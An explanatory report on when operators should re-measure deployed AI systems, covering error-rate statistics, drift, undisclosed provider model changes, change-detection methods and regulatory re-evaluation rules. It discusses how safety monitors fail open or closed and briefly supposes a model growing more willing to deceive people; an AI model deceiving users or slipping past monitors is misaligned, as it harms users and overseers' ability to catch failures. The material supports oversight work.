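# When and how to renew the baseline measurements of a deployed AI system

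## What is a baseline, and what goes wrong when it is out of date?

A baseline is a recorded set of measurements of a particular AI system, taken under stated conditions, that its operator compares with later measurements. Operators use baselines to decide how much a system may do without a human and when an alarm should sound. They also need one to judge whether a bad month is really worse than the month before. A new model, new rules, a serious incident or a redesigned workflow can leave an operator with accurate figures about a system it no longer runs. Re-baselining means measuring again after such a change and deciding which figures become the new baseline.

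Monitoring AI systems after release is a young practice. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held three workshops on it, and the center's staff reviewed 87 papers. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring, from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its effects on society. They list setting performance baselines as a gap, along with setting the "deviation thresholds" that should trigger a review, and they list detecting drift as a barrier. Some workshop participants asked quite basic questions, including whether anyone had established a baseline at all.

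### The system behind the figure

An operator has to measure the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that runs on the social network X had three incidents after someone changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that two were attributed to rogue employees and the other to a bad update. A test of the model without that prompt would have missed all three.

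Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes each result using five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome counted and the period. Two results concern the same thing only if all five match, or if someone has separately shown that the difference between them does not undermine the claim being made.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month for a retailer and may pay up to $200 without human approval. Before launch, the operator ran it on 1,000 test cases and counted 20 harmful errors (2%), such as paying someone who was not owed a refund. In Reynolds's terms, the object is this build of the model with its prompt, refund tools, memory, monitor and reviewers. The population is the rule the operator used to pick the 1,000 cases. The conditions include the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions,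 tools and memory and runs it through a task. The outcome is a harmful error under some written definition, and the period covers the test date and the version in use. If the operator rewrites the prompt or opens the service to business customers, it cannot assume the 2% rate still applies without evidence. Reynolds adds that a result does not apply to a later version just because the product kept its name.

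Reynolds asks for a reason to think that a given difference is harmless, and that reason can take little work to establish when the difference is small. He does not require a new test after every change, which would make every measurement worthless within a day because something in a live system always changes. The operator must still judge which changes deserve a new test.

### What the measurements decide

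Capability measurements show how much of the work a system can do. For the refund agent, this would be the share of requests it settles correctly. The operator uses this figure to decide whether to deploy the agent and which kinds of requests to send it.

Safety measurements show how often the system does harm, and how much. In this example, the measurement is the 20 errors in 1,000 cases. The operator uses safety measurements to set the ceiling, which is the most a system may do without further approval. This agent's ceiling is a payment of $200. When the system changes, somebody has to re-certify it, which means using new evidence to decide whether to approve the changed version and where to set its ceiling. Re-baselining supplies the figures for that decision.

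The operator must also measure the monitor, the component that scores each request and raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. (This report also uses "threshold" for the score at which a test counts as passed.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that it catches. These two rates at the chosen threshold are the monitor's operating point. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The refund agent's operator chose a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests. If about 9,800 of the month's 10,000 requests are harmless, the monitor raises about 98 false alarms. If, for illustration, it also catches 80% of the roughly 200 harmful requests, reviewers see about 258 flagged requests a month, of which about 160 are harmful. The operator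 can use these numbers to decide how many reviewers to employ.

If an agent has a 2% error rate and its monitor catches 80% of errors, the uncaught error rate is 0.4%, or about 40 harmful errors a month. This estimate holds only if the monitor catches the same share of errors whatever kind the agent makes. Reynolds constructs an example from legal research in which that condition fails. Reviewers catch an average of 90% of the defects in drafts from several AI systems. The systems with the best test scores fail mostly by leaving out a relevant authority, which is hard to notice, while the weak ones invent citations that any reviewer spots. The 90% average therefore overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch in the best systems' drafts. A refund agent with a new model could likewise make fewer errors, but of a kind its monitor rarely catches, and the old catch rate would not show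 this.

### How much 20 errors can show

Another 1,000 cases, chosen in the same way, might have produced 15 errors or 26. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For 20 errors in 1,000 the 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The method behind it, if an analyst applied it to many such samples, would capture the true rate about 95 times in 100. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

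(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.02), n the number of cases (1,000) and z is 1.96 for 95%.

At 10,000 requests a month, the interval corresponds to between 130 and 310 harmful errors, provided that live requests resemble the test cases. If every error were a wrongful payment of the full $200, the monthly loss would be between $26,000 and $62,000. An operator who bases the ceiling on $40,000, the loss at a 2% error rate, could therefore lose $22,000 a month more than that.

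The interval accounts for random variation in the sample, including some variation in the system's own behavior. Rao and colleagues note that an AI system may behave differently on identical inputs. The interval does not account for test cases that don't resemble real customers, or for changes to the system since the test. A year later, the reported interval is just as narrow, even if the agent now uses a different model.

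### Drift and discrete change

A baseline can go out of date slowly. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes performance as typically degrading when real conditions move away from those assumed in training. The refund agent's cases might change because a new product line has odd return rules, or because fraudsters gradually learn which stories work, even though nobody has changed the configuration. Because this drift is gradual, any date an analyst picks to separate "before" from "after" is somewhat arbitrary.

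A discrete change happens on a specific date, such as when the operator installs a new model, edits the prompt or connects another tool. But the operator may not know the date if a provider made the change. Many organisations use a model through an endpoint, an internet address where a provider serves it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers may alter the model behind an endpoint for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice.

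Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, asked for one token (a word or part of one), and recorded the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so they compared each day's 24 samples with the next day's and flagged a change only when the difference was both large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. That averages 0.86 a year per endpoint, or about one every 14 months, but the rate varied a lot between providers. One provider averaged 2.2 a year per endpoint, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

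These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no ground truth to check against. They asked four providers about earlier signals. Two did not reply and two would not share details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and one of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change to how the text is split into tokens. A signal like this gives an operator a reason to test the refund agent again, but it does not show whether the agent now makes more errors, fewer or the same number.

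Since the two kinds of change look so different, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends guarding against both. Operators should recalibrate alarm thresholds and statistical baselines at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update or a change of safety filter. They should also keep a timestamped record of every configuration change. Without one, people can spend weeks guessing why the error rate jumped.

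### False alarms and false reassurance

Suppose that the provider updates the model and the refund agent still makes harmful errors at the old rate of 2%. But its answers now read a little differently, and the monitor scores harmless requests higher than before, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%. Reviewers who used to see about 258 flags a month now see about 650, and the operator naturally concludes that the agent has become less reliable. The operator cuts the ceiling to $50 and pays people to approve refunds that the agent would have handled correctly. Only about a quarter of the flags now mark real errors, down from more than half. Reviewers who keep opening harmless cases stop reading closely, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* warns that this alert fatigue can mask genuine incidents.

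The scores can also fall, so that the monitor flags fewer prompts and the monthly report looks better, while harmful requests it used to flag go undetected. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) say that a monitor "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share falls to half or less. In both cases, the operator still believes the share is the original 1%. Even with a current baseline, a lack of alerts is not strong evidence that a system is working well. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

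An out-of-date baseline can give false reassurance even when the monitor works correctly. If the update doubles the agent's error rate to 4% and the operator keeps quoting 2%, the agent makes 400 harmful errors a month under a ceiling that somebody chose expecting 200.

An out-of-date baseline can also hide a decline that follows an improvement, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose the operator checks 1,000 live cases every month and investigates if it finds more than 31 errors, the top of the original interval. A better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, but the operator leaves the threshold at 31. If the rate later quadruples, back to 2%, the monthly check will find about 20 errors and the operator won't investigate.

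England's National Health Service has met this problem in its hospital statistics. Its analysts plot a measure over time between two limits, spaced so that about 99% of points fall inside them when only chance is causing the variation. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) uses dice to show what happens when nobody redraws the limits. The example starts with 15 rolls of an ordinary die. The next 12 rolls have 20 added to each score, to imitate a new treatment with better results. The last three rolls use a die with only the faces 4, 5 and 6, and have 10 added to each score. These last scores, between 14 and 16, still look like a large improvement against limits calculated from the first 15 rolls, even though they are a sharp drop from the scores in the twenties and would show as one if the limits had been redrawn from those scores.

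### Renewing too readily

The same guide has a character called Shifty, who redraws the limits at every hint of change. In the dice exercise, Shifty redraws them after four points of the improved period, and the chart then signals something unusual in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although the dice procedure had not changed. Four points are too few to show how much a process normally varies. A companion guide for beginners, the NHS's *Making Data Count* (2022), gives the chance of four successive points above the average as up to 1 in 16 when nothing has happened, and recommends waiting for at least six or seven before calling it a trend. It also warns that managers who respond to chance variation can make the system more variable.

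In a worse case for an AI system, the change is real. The refund agent gets a new model, and the monthly check finds 35 errors in 1,000, which correctly sets off the alarm. The team traces the rise to the update, reasons that the old limit applied only to the old model, and records 3.5% as the new baseline. Under the same formula, the alarm now goes off only above 48 errors, so a month with 35 errors counts as normal, though nobody decided that 3.5% was acceptable. If the team renews the baseline with each version, small losses can add up.

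NHS England and NHS Improvement give a flow chart of three questions to ask before redrawing limits: whether the change is statistically significant, whether a real change in the process explains it, and whether it has lasted. Asking these questions would stop Shifty, but it might not stop the refund team, because after a few more months at 3.5% the answer to all three is yes. The chart reasonably applies to deteriorations as well as improvements, since the limits are meant to describe what the process currently does.

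Judging whether the current rate is tolerable requires a separate number that does not come from the system's own recent behaviour. The NHS beginners' guide describes a hospital trust whose emergency department could expect to meet its four-hour standard for between 75% and 92% of patients, against a target of 95%. Redrawing the limits would not change the target, and the guide concludes that the trust is very unlikely to reach it without changing how it works. Similarly, if the refund agent's operator had written down 3% as the highest rate it would accept, the agent would have failed that standard even if the operator accurately recorded the new baseline of 3.5%.

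## Which changes call for new measurements?

A change calls for new measurements if it affects how well the existing evidence supports the operator's claim about the system. The size of the change is a poor guide to this. For example, the refund agent's operator claims that the agent can safely pay up to $200 on its own, because it made 20 harmful errors in 1,000 test cases. Those results support the claim just as well after the colours of the refund page change. But they may no longer support it if the operator adds one sentence to the prompt telling the agent to accept a photo in place of a receipt.

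### The rule for aviation software tools

Aviation has a formal version of this test. The DO-330 standard covers tools that developers use to get aircraft software certified, such as a program that checks test results. Developers "qualify" a tool by showing that they can rely on its output, and must later decide whether the qualification still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules, drawing on an account by Pothon and colleagues.

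If the tool's version, requirements, environment, qualification level and supporting records are unchanged, the developer can reuse it without new work. If only the environment has changed, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must requalify it, after an impact analysis that identifies which parts of the old qualification are still valid. The test in every case is whether the change affects the relationship between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. If it does, the developer must requalify the tool, however small the change looks.

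The developer carries the burden of proof, and an operator of an AI system could usefully adopt the same rule. A team that wants to release a new prompt on Friday has an incentive to call the change minor. If the team has to show that the old measurements still apply, not knowing whether they do becomes a reason to test.

The analogy is weaker for a new AI model than for a new version of an ordinary software tool. An engineer can compare two versions of such a tool line by line and often show that an edit cannot affect some function. Nobody can yet do that reliably with two language models, so an impact analysis can rarely rule out an effect on anything the model does. Zietsman applies aviation's rules to the documents that instruct an AI system, such as its system prompt, rather than to the whole system. His reason is that the link between requirements and implementation in AI systems is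 "statistical rather than deterministic", in the words of a European aviation report he quotes. He is also promoting his own framework for writing these documents.

### Following a change through the argument

Reynolds arrives at a similar rule from the philosophy of science. He uses "projectibility" for the question of whether someone is justified in extending a result from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. An argument for deploying a system is usually a chain of such extensions. An update requires new justification only for the extensions whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes.

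The refund agent's chain might run like this. The 1,000 test cases resemble live requests. The agent errs on 2% of the test cases, which implies about 200 harmful errors a month in live use. The monitor catches 80% of these and reviewers correct every error it catches, which leaves 40 uncorrected. At $200 each, these errors cost the retailer at most $8,000 a month, which it has decided it can afford.

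If the retailer replaces half its reviewers, it needs to check whether the new ones correct the errors the monitor catches. It can do this with stored cases, without running the agent. If it opens the service to business customers, the test cases no longer resemble all live requests, and the retailer needs new error and catch rates for the new customers. It can keep the figures for existing customers unless the extra work overloads the reviewers. A new model could change the agent's error rate and, because the new errors may be of a different kind, the monitor's catch rate and the reviewers' success rate too. The retailer can then keep only the test cases, the definition of a harmful error and the $8,000 limit. Reynolds's rule therefore saves a lot of work after a staffing change but much less after a model change.

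In Reynolds's main example, which uses invented numbers, a law firm tests an AI research assistant on 200 requests about termination clauses. After lawyers review the memos, one still contains a substantive defect. The upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% limit the firm had set, so the result supports using the assistant for such requests. For a later model or database index, Reynolds gives no estimate and marks the claim "unresolved". That label fits any system just after an update, because the old result gives no reason to think the new version is worse but does not show that it is as good.

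He argues that how much to retest should depend on the stakes, how much the operator knows about the change, and how broad a use it has approved. If a supplier will not say what it changed, or will not let customers stay on a fixed version, the operator may have to settle for a narrower or conditional approval. Sometimes a supplier changes its models so often that the proposed use is impractical.

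The same default appears in robotics. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, warns against presuming that evidence about one configuration is still valid after a "material change". That leaves someone to decide what is material. For the refund agent, the governing test gives roughly these answers:

| Change | Example | Measure again | Usually keep |
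|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | Share of requests settled correctly; harmful-error rate; the monitor's false-positive and true-positive rates; reviewers' success with any new kind of error | Test cases, definition of a harmful error, largest acceptable loss |
| Rules | The retailer cuts the return window from 30 days to 14 | Correct decisions and harmful errors on the affected requests; the monitor's rates on those requests | Results for requests that the rule does not affect |
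| Incident | Fraudsters obtain 60 refunds with the same story | Error rate and monitor's catch rate for that kind of request; whether the test cases included anything like it | Results for requests that do not share the cause |
| Workflow | The retailer admits business customers, or halves the time for each review | Error and catch rates for the new customers; share of flagged errors that reviewers put right | Results for the unchanged agent on the old kind of request |

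Changes often happen together. A shorter return window, for example, probably comes with a new prompt. The operator can then keep its earlier results for other requests only after checking that the new prompt hasn't changed how the system handles those requests.

### Events, dates and deviations

Busy people forget to ask whether the old baseline measurements still apply. A trigger is an event, a date or a measured deviation that requires them to ask.

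Declared events include a new model, an edited prompt, a change of policy and an incident report. The operator can act on them easily and knows what has changed, so it can work out which links to re-examine. But an operator that relies only on them will miss gradual drift and any changes a supplier makes without notice.

Re-measuring on fixed calendar dates requires no announcement of a change and no system to detect one, but it delays the new measurements. If the operator re-measures every three months, a change that comes at a random time goes unmeasured for six weeks on average, during which the refund agent handles about 15,000 requests. If the change has doubled the rate of harmful errors from 2% to 4%, the agent makes about 300 more of them in that time.

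A measured deviation, such as a jump in the share of requests that the monitor flags, can reveal a change within days. But it gives little information about the cause, and the right response may depend on the cause. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a scheme for robots that treats a change in the system differently from a change in its surroundings. If the robot's own behaviour has moved away from its certified baseline, the operator restricts what it may do or evaluates it again. If the surroundings have gradually changed, the baseline is no longer a valid reference, and the operator should recertify the robot for the new conditions or redefine the conditions in which it may work.

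This distinction helps an operator decide what to measure, but it is less convincing for deciding what the system should be allowed to do in the meantime. If fraudsters learn new stories and the refund agent's error rate doubles, the retailer loses as much money as if a bad update had doubled the rate.

Sidhu and colleagues want alarms recalibrated both on fixed dates and after events. They say each review should examine the balance between false alarms and missed incidents, and the average time it takes to detect an incident, with a target that reflects the risk. Zietsman would have the governing document list the events that end its validity, set a maximum interval between reviews and name the person who must start one. Neither proposal comes with a trial showing that it catches more problems, so the case for combining scheduled and event-triggered reviews is that they miss different problems.

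### The UK government's table

The most detailed public scheme among these sources is the UK government's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference operating model dated May 2026. It sorts AI services into four risk tiers. R1 covers low-stakes uses such as internal look-ups, and R2 covers staff productivity tools and advice that binds nobody. R3 covers decisions about eligibility and priority, and R4 covers decisions with legal or safety consequences or that affect vulnerable people. A table then gives the response to five types of update in each tier. In plainer words:

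| Update | R1 (low) | R2 (medium) | R3 (high) | R4 (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or configuration | A colleague reviews it and logs it | Review plus regression tests | Change board approves it; trial release to a few users | As R3, plus respect for change freezes and a rehearsal of going back |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Compare with baseline | Rerun the evaluations | Rerun the full validation; experts review it | Independent validation and external audit |
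| New version of own model | Version number and change log | Rerun evaluations; check service levels | Release to 5%, 25%, then 100% of users, with a kill switch | "Quarterly re-certification supersedes" |
| Supplier changes the model | Notify the owner | Regression tests; check for changes in bias | Pause, revalidate and update the public transparency record | Halt until the service is revalidated and its senior owner signs off |
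| Knowledge base | Spot-check | Compare rate of unsupported claims with baseline | Expert panel; test of factual accuracy | Experts and independent evaluators, with a check of citations |

A rule for all tiers forbids "silent updates" and requires the team to record every change to a model. When the supplier makes the change, the service pauses by default until the team has revalidated it.

If a public body ran the refund agent, the agent might belong in R3, because it decides whether people are entitled to money. It would then have to stop when its supplier changed the model. If revalidation took two weeks, about 4,700 requests would have to be handled by hand, so the body would need reserve staff or the public would face long delays. The presumption that a supplier's model change stops the agent is still sensible for high-risk services, since the operator has usually had no chance to test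 the new model before it goes live.

The scheme has some inconsistencies and gaps. The pause is supposed to apply to all tiers, but at R1 a supplier's change only requires notifying the owner. The R4 entry for new versions is also unclear. If it lets a new version wait for the next quarterly review, the most critical services could run for almost three months on measurements of the previous version. All five rows concern the software or its data, so none covers a change of reviewers or a new group of users.

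Other parts of the model fill some of these gaps, so it uses events, dates and deviations together. Services in R3 and R4 must keep a quarterly re-certification record. Each tier has a minimum accuracy, from 70% in R1 to 95% in R4, below which a service must pause. Other reasons to pause include a serious security incident, a fairness gap that widens over two monitoring cycles, and a drift alert that lasts more than one cycle without action.

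The document is best read as a detailed draft, although it calls itself version 1.0 and describes its guidance as centrally endorsed. The UK government's *AI Technology Enablement* index, which lists it, carries a notice that the page is an alpha version, "not an official GOV.UK page", and for use only in developing content for future publication. Official guidance is much looser. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, tells teams to reassess risks "as required" and gives an update to the underlying model as one example of when they might.

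### How to notice a change nobody announced

A presumption to pause is useful only if the operator knows that the supplier has changed something. The simplest way to find out is to send the same test prompts at intervals and score the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou studied such changes early, in a 2022 paper on shifts in commercial machine-learning services and a 2023 preprint called *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*

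Fixed prompts measure what the operator cares about, but it takes many cases to detect a change reliably. If the refund agent's true error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, two runs of 1,000 cases have about a 75% chance of showing a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. If the rate rises to only 3%, the chance is about 30%. Someone also has to score every answer.

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of answers could have come from the same source, without anyone having to score them. Suppose the operator saved 200 answers in January and collects 200 more in March, using the same prompts. A program calculates how different the two batches are. It then shuffles all 400 answers into two random batches and recalculates the difference, repeating this thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is unlikely to explain it. When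 the batches contain several answers to each prompt, the program shuffles answers only with others to the same prompt.

Gao and colleagues' Model Equality Testing, from 2024, is the method of this kind that later researchers use for comparison, and it works on any model that returns text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes it as needing too many queries for continuous monitoring. For scale, an hourly check that collected 10 answers to each of 25 prompts would take 6,000 requests a day, about 18 times the refund agent's real traffic. Even a daily check would take 250, three-quarters of that traffic.

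Token-probability tracking, the method behind the endpoint survey by Chauvin and colleagues, is far cheaper. It needs only a few requests because the probabilities carry much more information than the token the model picks. Of the survey's 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. An endpoint serving such a model can still change, because each host decides how to run the model and the name on the endpoint does not fix those choices. We can't conclude from this that open-weight models change more often than others, since the count also depends on how many of the surveyed endpoints served them.

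The method works only if the supplier reveals token probabilities, and many operators will have to manage without them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a way to do so, called B3IT, which looks only at the tokens that come back. It relies on "border inputs", prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If the model's internal scores for the two leading tokens differ by d, and the temperature is T, it picks the higher-scoring token with probability

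1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the two tokens' scores are equal, the model picks each token half the time. If an update shifts one score by 0.02, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.5% to 49.5%, and an operator would need more than 150,000 answers in each batch for an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, the split becomes 88% to 12%, and about two dozen answers in each batch would be enough. B3IT first finds border inputs by sampling, then keeps sending them and compares the distributions of answers. On a test set of slightly altered models, it detected changes about as well as methods that use the probabilities, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that doesn't use them.

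When operators buy access through a reseller, the reseller could also substitute a different model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for auditing such intermediaries.

Tests of the endpoint can miss changes elsewhere in the deployed system. They would not show, for example, that fraudsters had started using a new story or that reviewers had started to skim. To detect such changes, the operator has to sample live requests and check what happened to them.

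### Why most alarms are false

When real changes are rare, most of an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a change has occurred in 1% of the checks an operator makes. The detector flags 90% of real changes, and it raises a false alarm in 5% of the checks where nothing has changed. In 1,000 checks, it would flag nine of the 10 real changes and raise about 50 false alarms, so only nine of its roughly 59 alarms, or about 15%, would be real.

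In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of checks in which something has changed, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. A stricter threshold can achieve that, but it will usually miss more real changes.

Daily checks increase the share of alarms that are false. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes a year per endpoint, or one on about 0.24% of days. Run daily, the same detector would raise about 18 false alarms a year and catch fewer than one real change, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. This is a good reason to set a threshold as strict as their 12 standard deviations. With monthly checks, about 58% of alarms would be real, but the refund agent would handle an average of about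 5,000 requests between a change and the next check.

Even a correct alarm may not matter to the operator. B3IT and token-probability tracking can detect changes far too small to affect refunds, so the share of alarms that coincide with a change in the error rate is even lower than the share that are correct.

Eide and Holt propose a scheme for robots that looks for a "spiral", in which several subsystems deteriorate together. They argue that when spirals are rare, most alarms will be false however the warning signs are combined. They recommend minor responses to weak triggers, such as more frequent monitoring, more human oversight or a somewhat narrower range of tasks when a composite risk score drifts upwards. An extreme drop in one critical ability leads to immediate restrictions and a new evaluation. A collision or a breach of a force limit immediately starts the procedure for bringing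 the robot to a safe state, regardless of the other scores.

Suppose that scoring each of the refund agent's test cases takes five minutes. A full test of 1,000 cases then takes 83 hours, and running it after each of 18 false alarms a year would take about 1,500 hours. Repeating the endpoint check takes almost no effort. With daily checks, a second alarm would raise the probability of a real change from 4% to 43%, and a third would raise it to 93%. After one alarm, the operator could repeat the check and ask the supplier; after two, read a sample of recent refunds; and after three, run the full test. However, a real change has only a 73% chance of setting off all three alarms. These figures assume that each check compares fresh answers with the same old reference, and that false alarms are independent. If a fault in the detector causes the first false alarm, it will probably cause the next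 two.

A mild response also has to disrupt the particular system little. Eide and Holt count a reduced scope among the mild responses, but lowering the refund agent's ceiling 18 times a year would send a lot of legitimate refunds to human staff. Their scheme is an untested proposal from a robotics company, and they acknowledge that they have no operating data for setting its thresholds. An operator who adopts something like it would need to record what each alarm turned out to be, because the 90% and 5% in this calculation are assumptions, and the operator's own detector may do better or worse.

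## When do laws and developers' own policies require re-evaluation?

Most rules on re-evaluation apply to companies that build AI models or sell AI systems for sensitive uses. They would rarely cover the retailer with the refund agent, although they might cover its model supplier. The rules in force in December 2026 mostly let the developer judge whether a change is large enough to need new evidence, and they tend to define the threshold with words like "substantial" and "material" rather than numbers. They differ more in who checks that judgement and how soon the evidence is due.

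### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to recruit staff or assess creditworthiness. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

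Suppose a company sells retailers a system that decides which customers may pay in instalments. If an unplanned model update makes the system's credit decisions less accurate, the update may affect compliance and so count as substantial. If the company starts selling the same system for screening job applicants, the purpose has changed.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The credit system could therefore retrain itself every month on new repayment records, within documented limits. It is less clear whether a provider could plan to replace the whole model in this way. The definition in Article 3 leaves out any change the provider planned, but the exception in Article 43 mentions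 only systems that keep learning. The European Commission's AI Office, which applies the Act, was still preparing guidelines in June on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The provider decides whether a modification is substantial and, for most uses, also carries out the new assessment itself. National market surveillance authorities can challenge the result. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the assessment must be complete before the provider puts the modified system on the market or into service. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a newsletter summary, explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system and retrains it could take on those duties.

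These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before these dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers public authorities' systems. This gives providers a reason not to update an old system, even when doing so would make it safer.

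### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which other companies build into many different products. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can meet these duties, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined".

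The Code's examples include not only changes to the model but also access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, serious incidents and near misses. Better test methods can also count, so a report may need updating even if the model hasn't changed. If the signatory makes the change itself, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. Otherwise, the Code calls only for an update within a reasonable time.

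Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exemptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) summarises them: OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. To use the last exemption, a provider compares the model with another whose risks it has already assessed. The model must score no higher than the other on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known difference likely to increase the risk.

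OpenAI's version of the first exemption is looser than the Code's. The Code's exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (what tools and access it has) have not changed. A model that became more willing to deceive people without becoming more capable would meet OpenAI's wording but not the Code's. The second exemption depends on a plan, which can slip. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentioned holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. The governance framework does not explain what happens to an overdue report when a successor is late.

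Under the same framework, OpenAI records its reasons for accepting a model's risks, along with the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them. Other operators could do the same. The refund agent's operator, for example, could write down that the $200 ceiling assumes the monitor catches at least 70% of harmful requests. If a later check found that it caught only 60%, nobody would have to argue about whether that was a material change.

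The Code also tries to separate the people who decide from the people who check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the Code, a head of research or product might own a risk, but the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also be responsible for the research or product work that may create it. So the person who wants to release an update should not be the only one judging whether the old evidence still applies.

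Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A retailer that fine-tuned a large model on old refund requests would use far less than that. The threshold determines who has the provider's duties, but it does not measure how much the model's behaviour has changed, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change it a lot.

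### California's rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

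The law does not define "substantially modified". It lets each large developer choose its own test but requires the developer to explain that test in a published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also its framework under this law. The framework's section on model reporting gives no separate test for a substantial modification, and its rules for updating a report cover only models subject to the EU Act.

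OpenAI's framework provides for "lighter-touch" tests when the company releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. The results help OpenAI decide whether it needs more safety measures or a new Model Report. This is a sensible way to screen small updates, but OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" run them.

### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes to AI products in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a medical device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can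 make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. It should not release a change that fails its tests.

Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules. For most devices, the manufacturer must make a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in the intended use. The manufacturer first decides whether a change meets this threshold, but the FDA can inspect its records and disagree.

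In a 2019 discussion paper that led to this system, the FDA gave the example of software that monitors the heartbeat, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided that the software still detects at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer could release such a version without a new review. But it would need the FDA's approval to advertise that the retrained software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, because doctors might treat a patient differently based on a prediction, and the original plan included no evidence about that use.

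### OpenAI's two frameworks

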